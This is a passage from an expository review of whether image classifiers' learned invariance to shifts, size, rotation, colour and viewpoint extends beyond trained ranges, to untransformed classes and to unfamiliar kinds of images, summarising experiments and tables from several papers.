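Azulay and Weiss then trained three networks of their own on CIFAR-10 to see what augmentation adds. One had no augmentation, one trained on images shrunk and placed at random on a black background, and one trained on images enlarged and cropped. They then tested how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label. Each kind of augmentation reduced these changes mainly for images like the ones it had produced, so training on shifts of small images did not give the network a general invariance to shifts.

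### Convolution with and without skipped positions

These failures may seem surprising, because convolutional networks are designed to handle shifts. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the filter's responses. The sum of the responses over all positions therefore does not depend on where the object is.

Most networks break this property by skipping positions to save computation, which is called subsampling. Suppose a filter responds with 5 at the third position in a row and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer keeps only the odd positions. The kept responses add up to 5. If the object moves by one pixel, the response moves to the fourth position, which is skipped, and the total becomes 0. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the layers together keep about one position in 60 in each direction, so the design guarantees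 exact invariance for only about one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Blurring the responses before subsampling them helps only partly. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a blurred response becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 after subsampling, and the response to the shifted input becomes 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, but if the next layer discards everything below 5, the totals become 0 and 6. In versions of the ImageNet networks with added blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the labels of about 15% of small photographs on a black background.

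Azulay and Weiss trained two similar small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without, and both reached about 80% accuracy. The network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for shrunken images on a black background, a kind of image it was never trained on. This invariance comes from the architecture, so it doesn't depend on how typical the image is. Removing subsampling takes much more computation, though, and they considered it impractical for large images.

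### Digits larger or smaller than any in training

Convolution offers no comparable help with size, because its filters have a fixed width in pixels. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, tested how far recognition extends beyond the trained sizes. They placed MNIST digits on a frame 112 pixels wide, which leaves room for enlargement, at sizes from half to eight times the original. They trained networks on digits of size 1, 2 or 4, or on a mixture of sizes from 1 to 4, and averaged the results over three random seeds:

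| Network | Trained sizes | Accuracy, sizes ½ to 1 | Accuracy, sizes 1 to 4 | Accuracy, sizes 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 88.3% | 50.8% | 11.9% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 27.9% | 79.9% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary | 4 | 11.5% | 54.4% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary | 1 to 4 | 88.2% | 99.1% | 74.0% |
| Scale-channel | 1 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| Scale-channel | 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Scale-channel | 4 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 96.6% |
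| Scale-channel | 1 to 4 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The ordinary convolutional network's accuracy dropped sharply once the digits were more than about 1.4 times larger or smaller than in training. Far from the trained size, it was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Training on every size from 1 to 4 worked very well inside that range but did not help outside it. Below size 1, the network did no better than one trained only on size 1. Above size 4, it did worse than one trained only on size 4, perhaps because fewer of its 50,000 training images were close to that size. Networks trained on the narrower ranges 1 to 2 and 2 to 4 did not extrapolate either. Learning that a digit keeps its label when it grows from size 1 to size 2 did not carry over to growth from size 2 to size 4.

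The scale-channel network's structure makes its invariance carry over to scales beyond the trained range. The network makes 17 rescaled copies of the image, each about 1.19 times the size of the one before, and cuts a window of the same size from the centre of each. It processes every window with the same weights and averages the 17 scores for each class (another version takes the highest score). If the digit doubles in size, each window's content reappears four places further along the row of copies. The scores shift with the content, so their average changes only because some scores enter or leave at the ends of the row.

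Exact invariance would need infinitely many copies, but 17 were enough to keep average accuracy between sizes 1 and 4 within 0.2 percentage points, whichever single size the researchers trained on. The range of this invariance depends on the copies rather than on the training data. Extending the row of copies let the network recognise a wider range of sizes, even though all its training digits had the same size. Accuracy was lower above size 4 partly because the largest digits no longer fit inside the frame.

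Using several scales did not help when the network learned its own weights for combining the scores from the different copies instead of averaging them. After training on size 2, this variant's accuracy was 78.2% between sizes 1 and 4, slightly below that of the ordinary network. Copies that show the digit at an unhelpful scale contribute little during training, so their weights can take almost any value without raising the loss, but those copies become important when the digit's size changes.

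CIFAR-10 photographs are a harder case because they are only 32 pixels wide. Halving them loses detail, and doubling them pushes part of the object out of the frame. After training at the original size, an ordinary network was about 40% accurate at half size and 30% at double size. The scale-channel networks were over 70% accurate at half size and about 50% at double size, but their built-in structure could not restore the missing information.

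### Angles outside the trained range

Tests with rotation avoid most of these losses, and they also show large drops in accuracy. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a convolutional network on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees either way and tested it on digits rotated into the other half of the circle. It classified 55.2% correctly, compared with 96.2% for the same kind of network when both training and test digits covered the full circle. Adding random rotations over the full circle to the half-circle training set raised accuracy on the other half to 99.1%.

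Every test image in this experiment is upside down relative to an orientation used in training. Turning the digits upside down swaps 6s and 9s, which probably explains some of the errors. But these two make up only about a fifth of the digits, too few to explain a drop of 41 percentage points. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down and hardly require extrapolation, so the network's accuracy on the other seven was probably below 55%.

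The researchers also tested a network with layers designed to be equivariant to quarter turns, and it scored only 55.6%. If its output had been exactly invariant to half turns, its accuracy would have been the same on both halves of the circle. Some part of the network must have broken the symmetry, so equivariant layers alone do not make the final output invariant.

Accuracy falls less on photographs than on handwritten digits. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (Li and Cheng, 2026) reports results for Vision Mamba, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet with random rotations of up to about 60 degrees. Its average accuracy was 71.3% at test angles inside that range and 52.9% at angles from 75 to 285 degrees. On handwritten digits with the same rotation limit, accuracy fell from about 95% near upright to about 40% at the far angles. Photographs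 may be easier because textures such as fur look similar at any angle. Li and Cheng also gave networks a second copy of each image, with its patches reordered as if it had been turned by 90 degrees, but this raised accuracy on photographs outside the range by only 1.3 points.

Li and Cheng's experiment with three-dimensional objects closely tests the chain argument. They trained networks on random rotations of up to 60 degrees about two axes and tested them on rotations about the third. Combining rotations about two axes can produce any rotation about the third, so a network exactly invariant to the trained rotations on every input would also have been invariant to the test rotations. A network without the reordered copies classified 89.6% of unrotated objects correctly but only 26.8% of those rotated about the untrained axis. With quarter-turn copies for the two trained axes, accuracy on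 the third rose to 38.2%.

The trained range can be wider than the augmentation range, because the original data may already contain different orientations. *An Exploratory Study into using Machine-Learning for Fast Step-by-step Emulation* (2026) trained networks to simulate the removal of blood clots from arteries. One model, Erwin, failed on an unseen rotation unless the training data contained a very similar one. Yet on one dataset, rotating the training data by 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) was enough to give good results. The vessels already varied in shape and direction, so the rotated examples covered many more directions than the rotations alone would have.

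Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained models to predict movement, using only orientations between 0 and 90 degrees. For ordinary networks without augmentation, the error at the worst untrained orientation was typically 13 times the error inside that range in a two-dimensional task and 17 times in a three-dimensional one. When these networks used their own predictions as the next input, the departure from symmetry grew with every step. Models with built-in equivariance had the same error at all orientations, but in the three-dimensional task it was still 43% of the error from predicting that nothing would change.

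Some networks do extrapolate to new angles. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators that draw an object at a requested rotation, a task that is again closer to equivariance than to invariance. The main experiment tested angles up to 45 degrees beyond the trained range. Ten networks that differed only in their random seed performed almost identically inside the range, with an average error of about half a degree at angles between the trained ones.

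The ten networks differed widely outside the trained range. Most failures were within about 15 degrees of the angle farthest from training. At the other untrained angles, four of the networks were accurate to within five degrees at least 99.8% of the time, while the other six were that accurate at most 81.7% of the time. Testing only inside the trained range could not have distinguished the two groups.

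Generators trained at every whole degree extrapolated much better than those trained at every 30 degrees, although both fitted their training angles. Wide spacing does less harm between the training angles than beyond them. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), a classifier of three-dimensional objects trained on rotations spaced 30 degrees apart, with a little random variation, did as well between the training angles as at them.

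### Colours and other factors outside the trained range

Hues form a circle, as angles do, but brightness and contrast have limits at which the image becomes white, black or plain grey. Researchers have tested colour ranges less often than angles and sizes. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) included colour in its tests of more than 2,000 models. The models predicted properties of simple scenes, such as an object's size and position and the colours of the object, floor and wall. The researchers trained the models only on values up to a threshold and tested them on values above it.

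On one dataset of computer-drawn scenes, in which most of the properties were colours, many models did well on colours between the trained ones but much worse on colours beyond them. Across the study, models tended to predict values too close to the training average. For example, a model trained on sizes from 1 to 6 might predict 5.5 for an object of size 8. Different architectures made similar mistakes, so agreement between models would not have been a sign that they were right.

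In the same experiments, when only one property was outside its trained range, the models usually still reported the others almost as accurately as in ordinary tests, although the results varied more between models. For instance, a model might misjudge the size of an unusually large heart but still locate it correctly, which means its estimate of position was largely invariant to size even beyond the trained sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg's ordinary networks, by contrast, could no longer recognise a digit once its size had changed enough. How far a learned invariance extends can therefore depend on which output the tester measures, even for the same kind of transformation.

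## Does a class inherit the invariance if only other classes were transformed?

An untransformed class usually inherits only part of the invariance. Invariance to blur transfers fairly well once the training set contains enough transformed classes, but invariance to rotation transfers very little.

In the digit example, a network trains on 4s at many angles but only on upright 7s. If its features do not change under rotation, it will classify tilted 7s as accurately as upright ones. But it may have learned separate features for upright and tilted 4s, as the augmented networks of Moskalev and colleagues apparently did, and then nothing connects a tilted 7 to an upright one. Accuracy on tilted 7s therefore helps show what kind of invariance the network learned from the 4s.

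### Transforming some people's faces but not others'

In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) ran this test with many more classes. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to tell apart the 388 people in FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 face photographs. They also trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

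For each training run, the researchers chose one transformation and a number of classes to apply it to. They transformed each image from those classes with a probability of one half and left images from the other classes unchanged. They then tested the network on transformed images from both groups. The network always had to choose among all the classes, so the task was equally hard however many classes were transformed.

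The researchers tried 12 transformations on the faces. On ImageNet they tried only blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps fine detail and removes the rest) and two kinds of noise. ImageNet's photographs already show objects in many sizes, orientations and colours, so no class is untransformed in those respects. They made the blur and noise strong enough that a network trained only on untransformed images scored below 10% on faces and below 15% on ImageNet.

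| Kind | Transformations | Accuracy on transformed images of untransformed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Greyscale, hues turned by 180° | High after only a few transformed classes |
| Filters | Blur, high-pass, horizontal and vertical filters, inverted contrast | Rises markedly with more transformed classes |
| Noise | White noise, random black and white pixels | Similar to filters on ImageNet, lower on faces |
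| Geometry | Width halved, rotation by 90° or 180° | Lowest; for rotation, rises by only a few per cent |

The colour result provides little evidence about transfer, because networks trained without colour changes already handled them fairly well, probably thanks to the varied lighting in the photographs. The low scores for noise on faces are also hard to interpret. Noise lowered accuracy on the transformed people too, so the task may have been too hard. Transfer failed most clearly for rotation. The networks recognised rotated faces of the people whose faces had been rotated in training, but accuracy on rotated faces of the other people barely rose, however many people the researchers added to the rotated group.

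Invariance seems to transfer better between similar classes. For filters and noise, accuracy on people whose faces were not transformed in training rose roughly in proportion to the number of people whose faces were. On ImageNet, accuracy on the untransformed classes rose much more slowly. Jang and colleagues suggest that this is because all faces share a layout, whereas ImageNet's classes range from dogs to buildings. The two experiments also used different networks, but on faces a third network, Inception, showed the same gradual rise as AlexNet.

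Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, found a similar dependence in larger and more recent models. They built a dataset of more than seven million images with controlled changes in pose, position, size, background and lighting colour. The models included vision transformers and CLIP, which was trained on a larger dataset. When only some classes varied during training, the models generalized to the variation in other classes only if those classes were very similar to the varied ones.

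### When the transformation gives away the class

When the researchers in the face experiment transformed only a few classes, the networks recognised transformed images of those classes almost perfectly. Accuracy on such images fell as the researchers transformed more classes. This seems odd at first, because more transformed examples should help a network handle the transformation.

The explanation is that the network can take a shortcut, using the rotation itself to identify the person. If only two people ever appear upside down in training, every upside-down training photograph shows one of those two. The errors fit this explanation, because the networks mostly mistook transformed images of people they had seen only untransformed in training for one of the people they had seen transformed.

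A short calculation shows why the shortcut is so useful at first and matters less later. Suppose that a network can tell only whether a face is upside down, and that $k$ of the 388 people appear upside down equally often. On upside-down training images, it does best by giving each of those $k$ people a probability of $1/k$, for a loss of $\ln k$. A network that also ignored the rotation would have a loss of $\ln 388 = 5.96$.

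| People shown upside down, $k$ | Loss when using only the rotation | Saving from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 5.27 |
| 194 | 5.27 | 0.69 |
| 387 | 5.96 | 0.003 |

When only one person is shown upside down, the network can identify that person from the orientation alone. When 387 people are shown upside down, the orientation rules out only one person, so the network has to use facial features to tell the others apart.

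When only 4s are tilted in training, training pushes the network towards the wrong label for a tilted 7, even though the loss has no term for a tilted 7. Each step on a tilted 4 raises the score for "4" and lowers the score for "7" on a tilted image. A network that labels every tilted image "4" makes no errors on the tilted training images. Extrapolation to larger angles is different because the training loss leaves the network's output there undetermined.

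The same problem can arise when a developer augments only the rare classes to balance the class sizes. If only the rare traffic signs appear tilted in training, the network may learn to read a tilted common sign as a rare one. A test on tilted images of the rare signs would not reveal this, and might even give an unusually high score.

### Shared and specialised neurons

The shortcut can't fully explain the failure with rotation, because recognition of the remaining people hardly improved as more people appeared rotated, even though the shortcut's benefit shrank. Jang and colleagues therefore examined individual neurons in the networks' second-to-last layer.

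They scaled each neuron's activity so that its maximum over all test images was 1. If the activity is $a$ for an image and $b$ for its transformed version, the neuron's invariance on that image is

$$h = 1 - \frac{|b-a|}{b+a}$$

A neuron with activities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.86, and one with activities of 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.22. The researchers left out cases where the neuron was inactive for both versions, since an inactive neuron is trivially invariant. This exclusion was safe because switching off each image's inactive neurons, 80 to 90% of the layer, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point overall.

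Invariance rose with the number of transformed classes, about twice as much for local changes such as blur as for geometric ones such as rotation. Networks with more invariant neurons were more accurate on the untransformed classes. Accuracy on the transformed classes showed no such relationship and could be high with hardly any invariance.

In the networks that learned little invariance, some neurons responded mainly to transformed images and others mainly to untransformed ones. For rotation, the neurons were spread widely between these extremes. A network can learn to recognise rotated faces with partly separate detectors, but those detectors have not been trained on the people shown only upright. Jang and colleagues regard this as a partial explanation and leave open why rotation produces specialised neurons while blur produces shared ones. They suggest that rotation is harder because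 it rearranges the parts of an object, so the network has to relate distant parts of the image.

### Classes with only five examples

Real datasets are more often long-tailed than neatly divided into transformed and untransformed classes. In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have thousands of varied examples and many have only a handful. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied whether the small classes benefit from the variety in the large ones.

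They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed examples so that the class sizes followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 2. Each training set had 7,864 images. The largest class had 4,828 images, the second-largest about 1,200, and the tenth about 50, while more than a third of the classes had the minimum of five. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 random orderings of the classes so that the result would not depend on which characters were rare.

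They rotated every image by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees in one version of the data, varied the background brightness in a second, and thickened or thinned the strokes in a third. They then measured the invariance error for each class on new test images as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence under random transformations.

The error rose steadily as classes got smaller for all three transformations. A network that gave stable answers for common characters at any angle changed its answers when rare characters were rotated. A plain convolutional network showed the same pattern as the ResNet used in the main experiments.

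Small classes contain fewer distinct characters and fewer angles, so the researchers ran a control to separate the two effects. They gave every class five original images and enlarged some classes only by adding more transformed versions of those five. The task became easier, but the error still rose as classes shrank, so the cause was largely the number of transformations the network had seen for each class.

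The simple form of the shortcut in the face experiment cannot explain this result, because every class here included rotated images. But five random angles leave gaps averaging 72 degrees around the circle, and nearly all the training images within such a gap come from the large classes.

The result also appears to conflict with a finding by Jang and colleagues. In their networks, neurons were almost equally invariant for transformed and untransformed classes, except when very few classes were transformed. One possible reason is that Jang and colleagues measured features, while Zhou and colleagues measured output probabilities. A change in the features that is too small to alter a confident prediction for a common character can still alter an uncertain prediction for a rare one.

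Showing the rare classes more often helped only a little. Delayed resampling draws images in their natural proportions for the first part of training (here 30 of 50 passes) and then draws all classes equally often. This lowered the invariance error, but the gap between large and small classes remained. Resampling only repeats the same five characters at the same five angles.

### Copying the variation from large classes to small ones

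Zhou and colleagues' remedy, generative invariance transfer, learns the variation from the whole dataset and applies it to the small classes. It has two stages:

1. The researchers train an image generator that takes an image and a random vector and produces a changed version of the image. The generator does not receive the class label, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to any class, such as a brighter background.
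2. They train the classifier on a mixture of original and generated images, usually half of each. A generated image keeps the label of its original. In most experiments, they generated new versions only for classes below a certain size.

The table shows accuracy averaged equally across classes. All the networks in it used delayed resampling and the ordinary loss. For the characters, the researchers also tried ordinary augmentation with the transformation they had used to make the dataset.

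| Images | Resampling only | With generated images | With the known transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background brightness | 42.2% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| Characters, stroke thickness | 39.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 77.3% | not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 42.7% | not tested |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0% | 17.4% | not tested |

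(CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

On the characters, the generated images also made the invariance error more even across classes, with the largest improvements in the smallest classes. For background brightness, they worked better than the known transformation, perhaps because the generator had also learned natural variation in handwriting. The gain on traffic signs was large, but it was smaller over a stronger baseline. With a loss function designed for classes of unequal size, the generated images raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.4%.

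The method depends on the quality of the generator. Its images were poorer than real ones, and using them for every class hurt the large classes, which already had enough real variety. On traffic signs, accuracy was 66.2% when all classes received generated images and 75.2% when only classes with fewer than 25 examples did. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, the method brought no improvement. Zhou and colleagues did not try it on the rotated characters because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images. The method is therefore untested on rotation, the transformation that transferred worst between faces.

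### Augmenting every class

These experiments deliberately leave out transformations that a developer can often supply. Zhou and colleagues gave each training image one fixed transformation, whereas ordinary augmentation draws a new one each time the image is used. With ordinary augmentation, a class with five images would appear at 250 random angles over 50 passes through the data, instead of five, even without resampling. The failures show that networks share invariance poorly between classes, not that augmentation fails when a developer applies it to every class.

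Augmenting every class with the right transformation removes much of the problem, although it cannot replace missing examples. It raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for stroke thickness but by only two for background brightness. Standard augmentation also performs about as well as the generator. On CIFAR-10 with the ordinary loss, RandAugment, which applies random changes from a fixed list, reached 78.8%, compared with 77.3% for the generated images. With the loss designed for unequal classes, the generated images scored about one point higher than RandAugment.

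Some transformations make the label wrong for certain classes. A developer who wants a classifier to recognise digits at every angle may therefore rotate all of them except the 6s and 9s. This recreates the shortcut, because no upside-down image in training is then a 6 or a 9. The classifier may misclassify even a slightly tilted 6 if no 6 was tilted in training. Rotating the 6s and 9s over a smaller range would avoid that error, but it would not remove the shortcut.

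In other cases, the developer knows that the classifier should ignore some change but cannot produce it from the available images.

### New viewpoints

A computer can rotate a photograph of an aircraft, but it can't rotate the aircraft itself to show its other side, because the photograph doesn't contain that side. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, tested how far networks can make up for this missing information using what they have learned about other objects.

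Cooper and colleagues trained networks to tell apart 50 3D models, such as 50 aircraft, using 4,000 images of each. Between 10 and 40 of the models appeared in every orientation. The rest appeared only in a limited set, for example through a full turn about one axis with slight tilts about the other two. The researchers then tested the networks on these models in the orientations missing from training.

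The networks did best in orientations close to the familiar ones and in those that looked like a familiar view rotated within the image plane. Accuracy in these orientations was always well above the 2% expected from guessing, and it improved as more models were shown in every orientation. In the other orientations, accuracy was at or below the level of guessing. The transformation shortcut would produce scores below that level, because a network that links unusual orientations with the fully shown models will name one of those models instead of the correct one.

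The pattern was the same for convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and neither pretraining on ImageNet nor halving the training data changed it much. The invariance also carried over between very different objects, from aircraft to abstract figures made of blocks. When the researchers added random in-plane rotations to all the training images, the networks became accurate in the orientations these rotations cover but still did no better than guessing in the rest. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because parts of an object hide one another as it turns.

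This is more transfer under in-plane rotation than Jang and colleagues found. They trained on only one rotation of the faces at a time, 90 or 180 degrees, while the aircraft appeared in a continuous range of orientations. The continuous range may have helped the networks connect one view to the next, but the studies also used different images and networks. Cooper and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for deciding that a network generalizes to an orientation, so their result is partial transfer, well short of full invariance.

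Madan, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations*, trained networks to identify both an object's category and its viewpoint. The networks handled category–viewpoint combinations missing from the training data better when that data included more of the other combinations. A developer who cannot photograph every class from every side can therefore still gain from covering more classes and sides, but needs to test the missing combinations separately.

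### Backgrounds and classes added later

Replacing a background requires knowing which pixels belong to the object. Rare classes are especially prone to background shortcuts because their few photographs often share a setting. If all the snow foxes in a training set stand in snow, snow predicts the label as well as the fox does. This reverses the shortcut with faces, since here the missing variation identifies the class. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) also argues that scarce and biased examples make such cues easy for a network to fit.

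Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OFBD* that training on long-tailed data increased the influence of background features on the weight updates, most of all for rare classes. Their method keeps a region showing the object and fills the rest of the picture from another image. A second step reduces the weight of features that look like background. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, accuracy on the rare classes rose from 9.1% to 23.9%, while accuracy on the common ones hardly changed. The experiment measured reliance on backgrounds rather than invariance error, and the accuracy gain reflects the combined effect of both steps.

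When a class is added after training, the developer may have only a few examples of it and may not want to retrain the whole network. The shortcut does not affect such classes, because the network never learned that a transformed image cannot belong to them. This may be why *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reports good transfer to classes absent from training.

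*Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) tested networks on aerial photographs of kinds of scene added after training, with only one or five labelled examples of each. All the networks were almost invariant to quarter turns on the new classes, including those trained without deliberately rotated views. Aerial photographs have no natural upright direction, so the original classes probably already contained roads, fields and buildings at every angle.

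## Does the invariance hold for kinds of images absent from training?

Learned invariance often carries over to new objects that resemble the training objects, but it is much weaker on very different images. Some researchers report strong invariance on unfamiliar images and others report hardly any. Part of this disagreement is about how to measure invariance.

### New classes of object

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, in which Biscione and Bowers tested six transformations separately. They rendered objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D computer models, without texture on a black background. The training set had 2,500 objects from ten classes, such as bottles, buses and tables, and the test objects came from ten other classes, such as guitars, cars and sofas. A second test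 used photographs of real objects, including cows, cups and pears.

A classifier trained on bottles and buses has no output for "guitar". Retraining it on guitars would add one, but can erase the invariance the experiment is meant to measure. Biscione and Bowers avoided retraining in two ways.

One approach was to train a network to judge whether two pictures show the same object. This same/different network turns each picture into 512 numbers, takes the differences between the two lists, and computes a score that should be 0 for the same object and 1 for different objects. It accepts any pair of pictures, so the researchers could test it on guitars straight away. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

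| Transformation | Accuracy, new ShapeNet classes | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| Shift | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Scale | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Brightness | 98.5% | 94.8% |
| Contrast | 97.9% | 93.3% |
| Viewpoint | 82.7% | 66.7% |

Networks trained on untransformed objects scored between 50% and 55% in all of these tests, so the high scores came from the transformations in training. On photographs, scores fell by two to five percentage points for most transformations and by 16 for viewpoint. The viewpoint score on photographs was only 13 points above that of a network trained on a single viewpoint.

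The other way was to compare features in seven standard classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. The researchers showed each network a target object and five candidates, all randomly transformed, and one of the candidates was the same object as the target. They counted the network as correct if the features of that candidate were the most similar to the target's. Their measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features $a$ and $b$:

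$$C(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

On new ShapeNet classes, the networks chose correctly about 90% of the time for every transformation except viewpoint, where they were right about 70% of the time. Guessing would give 20%. On photographs, the average score was 6.5 points lower according to the paper's appendix, but about 16 points lower according to its main text.

A network can also score well on similarity by giving all objects nearly the same features. To correct for this, Biscione and Bowers subtracted the average similarity $U$ between different objects from the average similarity $I$ between versions of the same object, then divided the result by $1-U$. If $I$ is 0.9 and $U$ is 0.6, the adjusted invariance is 0.75. The trained networks were strongly invariant by this measure too, on new classes and across most of each transformation's range.

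Networks trained on only five objects from each of the ten classes did as well as networks trained on 500 from each. However, training on one transformation, such as shifts, did not improve invariance to another, such as rotation. The only exception was brightness and contrast, where training on either improved invariance to the other.

These tests were fairly easy because the researchers had removed the backgrounds from the photographs and converted them to greyscale, which made them look more like the training images. The results are therefore clearer evidence of transfer to new shapes than of transfer to ordinary photographs. *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for networks, provides images for repeating such comparisons with other models.

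### From digits to clothing

Lyle and colleagues found the opposite when they trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits in four orientations and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing and shoes. They measured how much the output varied across the four orientations of each image. During training, this variance fell for digits and rose for clothing. The clothing results also differed much more between random seeds, as one would expect if training on digits leaves the response to clothing largely undetermined.

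Moskalev and colleagues made the change from digits to clothing gradual. They mixed the two kinds of image pixel by pixel, with a share $\beta$ of clothing:

$$x_\beta = (1-\beta)\,x_{\text{digit}} + \beta\,x_{\text{clothing}}$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, for example, a pixel with brightness 0.8 in the digit and 0.4 in the clothing gets a brightness of 0.7. The researchers compared networks trained with augmentation to networks with built-in invariance. They measured invariance error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's outputs before and after transformation. The augmented networks' error rose rapidly even when the images contained only a little clothing. The networks with built-in invariance kept a low error throughout and lost less accuracy.

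The two kinds of network had been almost equally accurate on pure digits, although their logit errors and saliency maps already differed. A developer who checked only accuracy would have had no warning that the invariance would fail so soon.

### Penalising changes in the output

Moskalev and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for changes in the logits. The training program minimised

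$$L(f(x),y) + \nu\cdot\tfrac12\,\|f(x)-f(gx)\|^2$$

where $\nu$ sets the weight of the penalty. They raised $\nu$ until the saliency maps for different orientations had a similarity of at least 0.95. All the networks in the comparison, including those with built-in invariance, trained on transformed images:

| Training | Accuracy, rotations | Logit error, rotations | Accuracy, cyclic shifts | Logit error, cyclic shifts |
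|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 96.2% | 50.8 |
| With penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 93.1% | 0.01 |
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 96.6% | 0.00 |

The penalty almost eliminated the invariance error on digits, and the error stayed low as the researchers mixed in clothing. But accuracy on rotated digits fell by six points, and the penalised networks did not keep their accuracy on mixed images as well as the networks with built-in invariance did. (With shifts, they did hold up better than the augmented networks.)

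The researchers' explanation for the lost accuracy is that the penalty makes a network less sensitive to changes of every kind. They first analysed a linear network with weights $W$, trained on the penalty alone with one image $x$ and one transformation $g$. Writing $\varepsilon = x - gx$ for the difference between the two versions, the weights after training time $t$ are

$$W(t) = W(0)\,e^{-\varepsilon\varepsilon^{\top} t}$$

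The penalty therefore shrinks the weights in the direction of $\varepsilon$ and does not change them in other directions. For example, suppose an image has two pixels of brightness 3 and 1, and a transformation swaps them. A network with weights 5 and 1 outputs 16 before the swap and 8 after it. The penalty moves both weights to 3, so both outputs become 12. The length of the weight vector falls from 5.1 to 4.2, and the output no longer depends on which pixel is brighter.

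In this small example, the network loses only the sensitivity that it needed to lose. The proof shows only that the penalty cannot increase the network's greatest sensitivity, so the evidence for a broader loss comes from experiments. A broader loss would also make the network respond less to the differences between a 3 and an 8. For the full networks, the researchers measured the largest factor by which a small change in the image can change the output. This factor was considerably smaller with the penalty, including in a version that scaled the penalty by the size of the logits.

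This also makes the low error on clothing harder to interpret, because it may partly reflect a weaker response to any image. The drop in accuracy depends on how strongly the developer enforces the invariance. Yang and colleagues' penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points, but they did not aim for near-perfect invariance.

A penalty computed on training images is still not applied to other images. *Generative Hints* (2025) points out that a network trained with augmentation can violate the invariance even on new images of the same kind as its training data. Its method trains an image generator on the data and applies the penalty to the generated images as well. This extends the penalty to many more images, but only of the kind that the generator has learned to produce, so a generator of digits would not help with shoes.

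### Partial transfer

Kvinge and colleagues tested convolutional networks on a wider range of unfamiliar images. They trained ten networks on randomly rotated digits and ten with layers designed to be equivariant to 45-degree rotations, and used a group of untrained networks for comparison. The test images included digits with six levels of noise, blurred digits, digits with black and white reversed, handwritten characters from many alphabets (the Omniglot dataset) and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

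They divided the distance an image's features moved under rotation by the average distance between the features of different images from the same collection. By this measure, the augmented networks were much more invariant on unfamiliar images than the untrained ones, and only slightly less invariant than the networks with equivariant layers. Training on rotated digits had evidently produced some features that also tolerate rotation in other images.

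The output probabilities gave a different ranking, with the untrained networks first, the networks with equivariant layers second and the augmented networks last. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance generalizes mildly. They warn that apparent invariance on very different images may only be insensitivity, and suggest using equivariant architectures when invariance is critical and unfamiliar images are likely.

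Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, tested many more transformations. They pasted photographed objects onto photographs of nature and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of 18 transformations, including rotation, changes of hue and blur. They then measured each network's sensitivity to its own transformation:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{average distance between two transformed versions of an image}}{\text{average distance between two random images}}$$

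The distances are between features in the second-to-last layer. A sensitivity of 0.15 means that transforming an image moves its features 15% as far as replacing it with another image would.

The researchers tested the networks on the training objects, on new objects, on patterns of random pixels and on CIFAR photographs. They also reversed the experiment by training networks on random patterns. The table shows the average sensitivity over all 18 transformations, with that of networks trained on untransformed images in brackets:

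| Test images | Trained on objects | Trained on random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects or patterns as in training | 0.14 (0.39) | 0.12 (0.65) |
| New ones of the same kind | 0.15 (0.42) | 0.44 (0.69) |
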